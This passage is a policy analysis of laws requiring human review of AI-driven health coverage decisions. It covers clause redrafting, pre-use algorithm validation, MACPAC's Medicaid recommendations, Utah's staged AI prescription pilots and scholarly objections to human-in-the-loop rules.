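Some exemptions are sensible, but when an organisation can exempt itself without telling anyone, outsiders cannot distinguish a lawful exemption from a violation, as happened with New York City's hiring law. The remedy is to require registration, so that an exemption takes effect only when the regulator publishes it and expires after a fixed time. The organisation would also have to report how many decisions the exemption covered and how many of those it later reversed. This creates paperwork for small organisations, and the regulator needs staff to read the reports. Even without such staff,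 journalists and patients' lawyers could search the register.

### Rewriting a weak clause

A doctor's signature under a software recommendation may satisfy the clause "AI shall not be the sole basis for a denial," even though the clause sounds strict. The table shows how to improve it one change at a time.

| Change | New wording | Gap it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name who owes the duty | "A health plan, or a company acting for it, shall not use AI as the sole basis for a denial." | Contractors that claim the law binds only the insurer | New contracts, and lawsuits over self-funded plans |
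| 2. Require a decision-maker | "...shall not deny coverage or payment unless a licensed professional with expertise in the patient's condition makes the decision." | Signatures that defeat the word "sole"; disputes about what counts as AI | About 1,700 hours in the example, including denials that no software touched |
| 3. Widen "deny" | "...shall not deny, reduce or end coverage or payment, or let it lapse while the treating clinician still recommends the care, unless..." | Partial approvals, expired stays and payment cuts after care | More files to review, including billing disputes |
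| 4. Define the decision | "...makes the decision after examining the patient's records, and before seeing any software summary or recommendation." | Approval without reading | Loss of the time that summaries save |
| 5. Require proof | "The plan shall record the reviewer, the time, the documents opened and the reasons, and give the patient a copy on request." | Reviews that nobody can verify | Logging, and closer monitoring of staff |
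| 6. Check a sample | "Independent clinicians shall re-examine a random sample of approvals and denials, and the plan shall report the results." | Wrong approvals, and wrong denials that nobody appeals | About 830 hours for a 5 per cent sample |
| 7. Control exemptions | "An exemption takes effect when the regulator publishes it and expires after one year." | Organisations that quietly exempt themselves | Filing, and staff at the regulator |

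The second change has the greatest effect, because it replaces a ban on one bad method with a duty on a particular person. The third matters most to the man in the pneumonia case, because his plan could not let his coverage lapse on day 14 against his clinician's advice before a professional had decided. A nursing facility earns money from longer stays, so its clinicians may recommend more days than patients need, but the plan's professional can still refuse the extra days.

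The third change also covers clerical refusals, which don't need a doctor's review. MACPAC describes a state whose Medicaid system automatically refuses incomplete requests, tells the provider why and asks for a new submission. The clause could allow these refusals if the message identifies what is missing. Plans might then start calling difficult requests incomplete, so the sample in the sixth change should include returned requests.

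The fourth change has the largest drawback relative to its benefit, because a reviewer who never sees the software's summary may overlook a test result that the software would have found in a 300-page record. A compromise is to let the reviewer record a provisional decision first, then see the summary and explain any change of mind. This preserves the reviewer's independent judgment and shows the auditor how much the software influenced the final decision.

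The finished clause doesn't guarantee that a decision is correct. If a state enacts it and a court finds that ERISA preempts it, the clause can't bind self-funded employer plans. Congress could enact the same words for every plan.

### Testing coverage software before its use

Oliva's 2026 article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, which Monahan reviews, proposes a model state law called the Algorithm Validation Act. The law would avoid the problem of binding employer plans by regulating the software instead. Vendors would have to validate a coverage algorithm before use, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Specialised state offices with data scientists, biostatisticians and civil rights lawyers on staff would enforce the law, and patients could also sue.

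The legal argument is that a state testing a product regulates the product, not the employer's health plan. States already regulate pharmacy practice and tax insurers, and although both affect employer plans, no one seriously argues that ERISA preempts them. Monahan notes that Oliva concedes courts might disagree. If they did, the law would still apply to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care, government and church plans, and the insurance that employers buy. Only self-funded plans, where the gap is widest, would be excluded.

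Insurers may object that testing would stifle innovation. Oliva answers that if validation makes a clinically unsound algorithm uneconomical to sell, "that is a regulatory success." This argument is persuasive for unsound software, but the testing fee could also deter a small vendor with a good product, so the price and speed of the tests matter.

Choosing the right answers for the test is harder. Mello and colleagues warn that tools trained on insurers' past decisions can treat old denials as correct and repeat them. If a state tested against the same decisions, an algorithm that copied an insurer's mistakes would score well. Independent clinicians would have to decide the test cases afresh, which is slow but feasible for a few thousand files. Testing still wouldn't require anyone to read a particular patient's record, so it can supplement the rewritten clause but not replace it.

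### MACPAC's recommendations for Medicaid

MACPAC made four recommendations in June 2026:

- CMS should issue guidance that, in Medicaid managed care, a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorise every denial or partial denial on medical necessity, and that automation alone may not make one.
- CMS should amend its regulations to put a similar duty on fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays providers directly and no equivalent rule exists.
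- CMS should explain how states can use existing inspections and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
- States should amend their contracts to make plans disclose the automation they use and how they test it.

Plans could continue to automate approvals. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that none of the four recommendations would affect direct federal Medicaid spending. MACPAC expects little disruption because the states and plans it interviewed said that people already review their denials. That makes the proposal easy to adopt, but it also suggests that the first recommendation would change little unless the interviewees were wrong about their own practice. The disclosure duties might reveal whether they were.

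The existing managed care regulation requires that an individual *make* the decision to deny. Under MACPAC's proposed guidance, this would mean that someone must "review and authorize" denials, including those that software proposes. A plan could treat this as permission to let software draft every denial for a person to sign. MACPAC acknowledges that such reviewers may not be thorough, but its first recommendation includes no way to detect this. The guidance would be better if it kept the word "make" and added a duty to record the reasons.

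### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing a schedule that requires less human review as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults there under a one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For the next 400, they review prescriptions afterwards, and from then on they check only a sample.

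The published accounts disagree on how prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each early prescription and a weekly sample at the end. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes two physicians at the start and a monthly 10 per cent sample at the end. A monthly check could leave a faulty update running for weeks longer than a weekly one. To settle the question, an auditor should read the company's proposal and safety protocol, which the state incorporated into its agreement.

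ABC News reports that moving to the next stage requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are good conditions to have in writing, but they are weaker than they sound. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so even a mediocre program would probably pass. Physicians in the first stage see the AI's prescription before judging it, so automation bias could raise the agreement figure. Asking them to prescribe first and compare afterwards would make a better test.

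The pilot is an unusually well-documented exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names the company, limits the relief to the services in the company's proposal and lasts twelve months. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. However, a state can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission.

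Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, which lets AI renew prescriptions, provoked more opposition. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10 per cent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before launching.

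Public Citizen (2026) raised the broader objection that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The designers intend this, and it may be reasonable for low-risk treatments, but a staged rule should restore full review when the sampled error rate passes a set limit. It should also do so when the company makes a substantial change to the model, because the early evidence concerns the old version. Staging is a poor fit for coverage denials, where each patient who goes without a review bears the full harm of a mistake, but it suits automated approvals much better.

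### Objections to requiring human review

**Review adds delay.** MACPAC cites vendors' reports of median approval times as short as 29 seconds, which no human reviewer could match. In the 2024 survey of physicians that The Regulatory Review cites, 88 per cent agreed that insurers' delays lead to more visits and avoidable hospital stays. The rewritten clause does not affect fast approvals, so the delay falls on people whom the software would otherwise have refused immediately, and they gain little from a quick refusal. Some of them would still wait longer for a correct approval. A drafter could add that a request counts as approved if the plan misses its deadline. The plan would then pay for some unnecessary care, but it could avoid this by hiring enough reviewers.

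**People may do worse than the software.** This objection gets stronger as models improve, and the trials of doctors working with AI give it some support. Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the software is wrong. Imagine a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of wrong denials but also mistakenly overturns 2 per cent of correct ones:

| Per 1,000 denials the software recommends | Software wrong 50 times | Software wrong 10 times |
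|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials the reviewer leaves in place | 20 | 4 |
| Correct denials the reviewer overturns | 19 | 20 |
| Total errors after review | 39 | 24 |

The reviewer reduces total errors from 50 to 39 in the first case and raises them from 10 to 24 in the second. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3 per cent. But the two kinds of error are not equally bad. In the second case, the reviewer cuts wrongful refusals from 10 to 4, but the plan pays for about 20 treatments it could have refused. A legislature that cares mainly about wrongful refusals should keep the reviewer in both cases. One that wants the fewest errors overall should use the measured rates to decide whether to keep the reviewer, which is another reason to require the sample.

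Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

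The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. What the person needs depends on the role. Someone who corrects errors needs expertise, time and access to the records, while someone who hears a patient's side must be reachable and able to act on what the patient says. Someone who is there only to take the blame could fill that role without any of these.

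Their criticism is the best reason not to enact a review requirement alone. If the reviewer's role is to stop wrongful denials, the regulator can test reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among real files, and can suspend the software when they miss too many. A plan that has to pass this test, using software the state has already validated, can't defend itself just by showing that a reviewer signed off. Green's demand for evidence beforehand also fits public programs such as Medicaid or the WISeR pilot, where the government is the buyer and can refuse to buy. That demand is harder to impose on a private insurer, and voting on each algorithm would be slow.

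None of this removes the risk entirely. Legislators may pass the review duty, which is popular and looks cheap, without the testing, which needs a budget. Green's warning would then apply in full.

One broad rule may duplicate sector law. Insurers already work under many regimes, and Oliva warns in *AI & Health Insurance* that they could face more than 50 sets of state and federal rules on coverage algorithms. MACPAC heard similar complaints from managed care plans and providers. Adding a general statute could make a hospital document the same review twice in different formats.

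The usual solution is to exempt organisations that another law already regulates, as Colorado largely does for hospitals and health plans under federal privacy law. That again leaves decisions without required review, since a privacy law doesn't require anyone to review a denial. A better clause would accept compliance with another rule only if that rule requires an equivalent review of the same decision, and would let one record satisfy both regulators. A Medicare Advantage plan could then rely on the review Medicare already requires for the woman's denial, but would still need a reviewer for a payment cut that the Medicare rule doesn't cover. The regulator should publish a list of equivalent rules so that each plan's lawyers don't decide for themselves.
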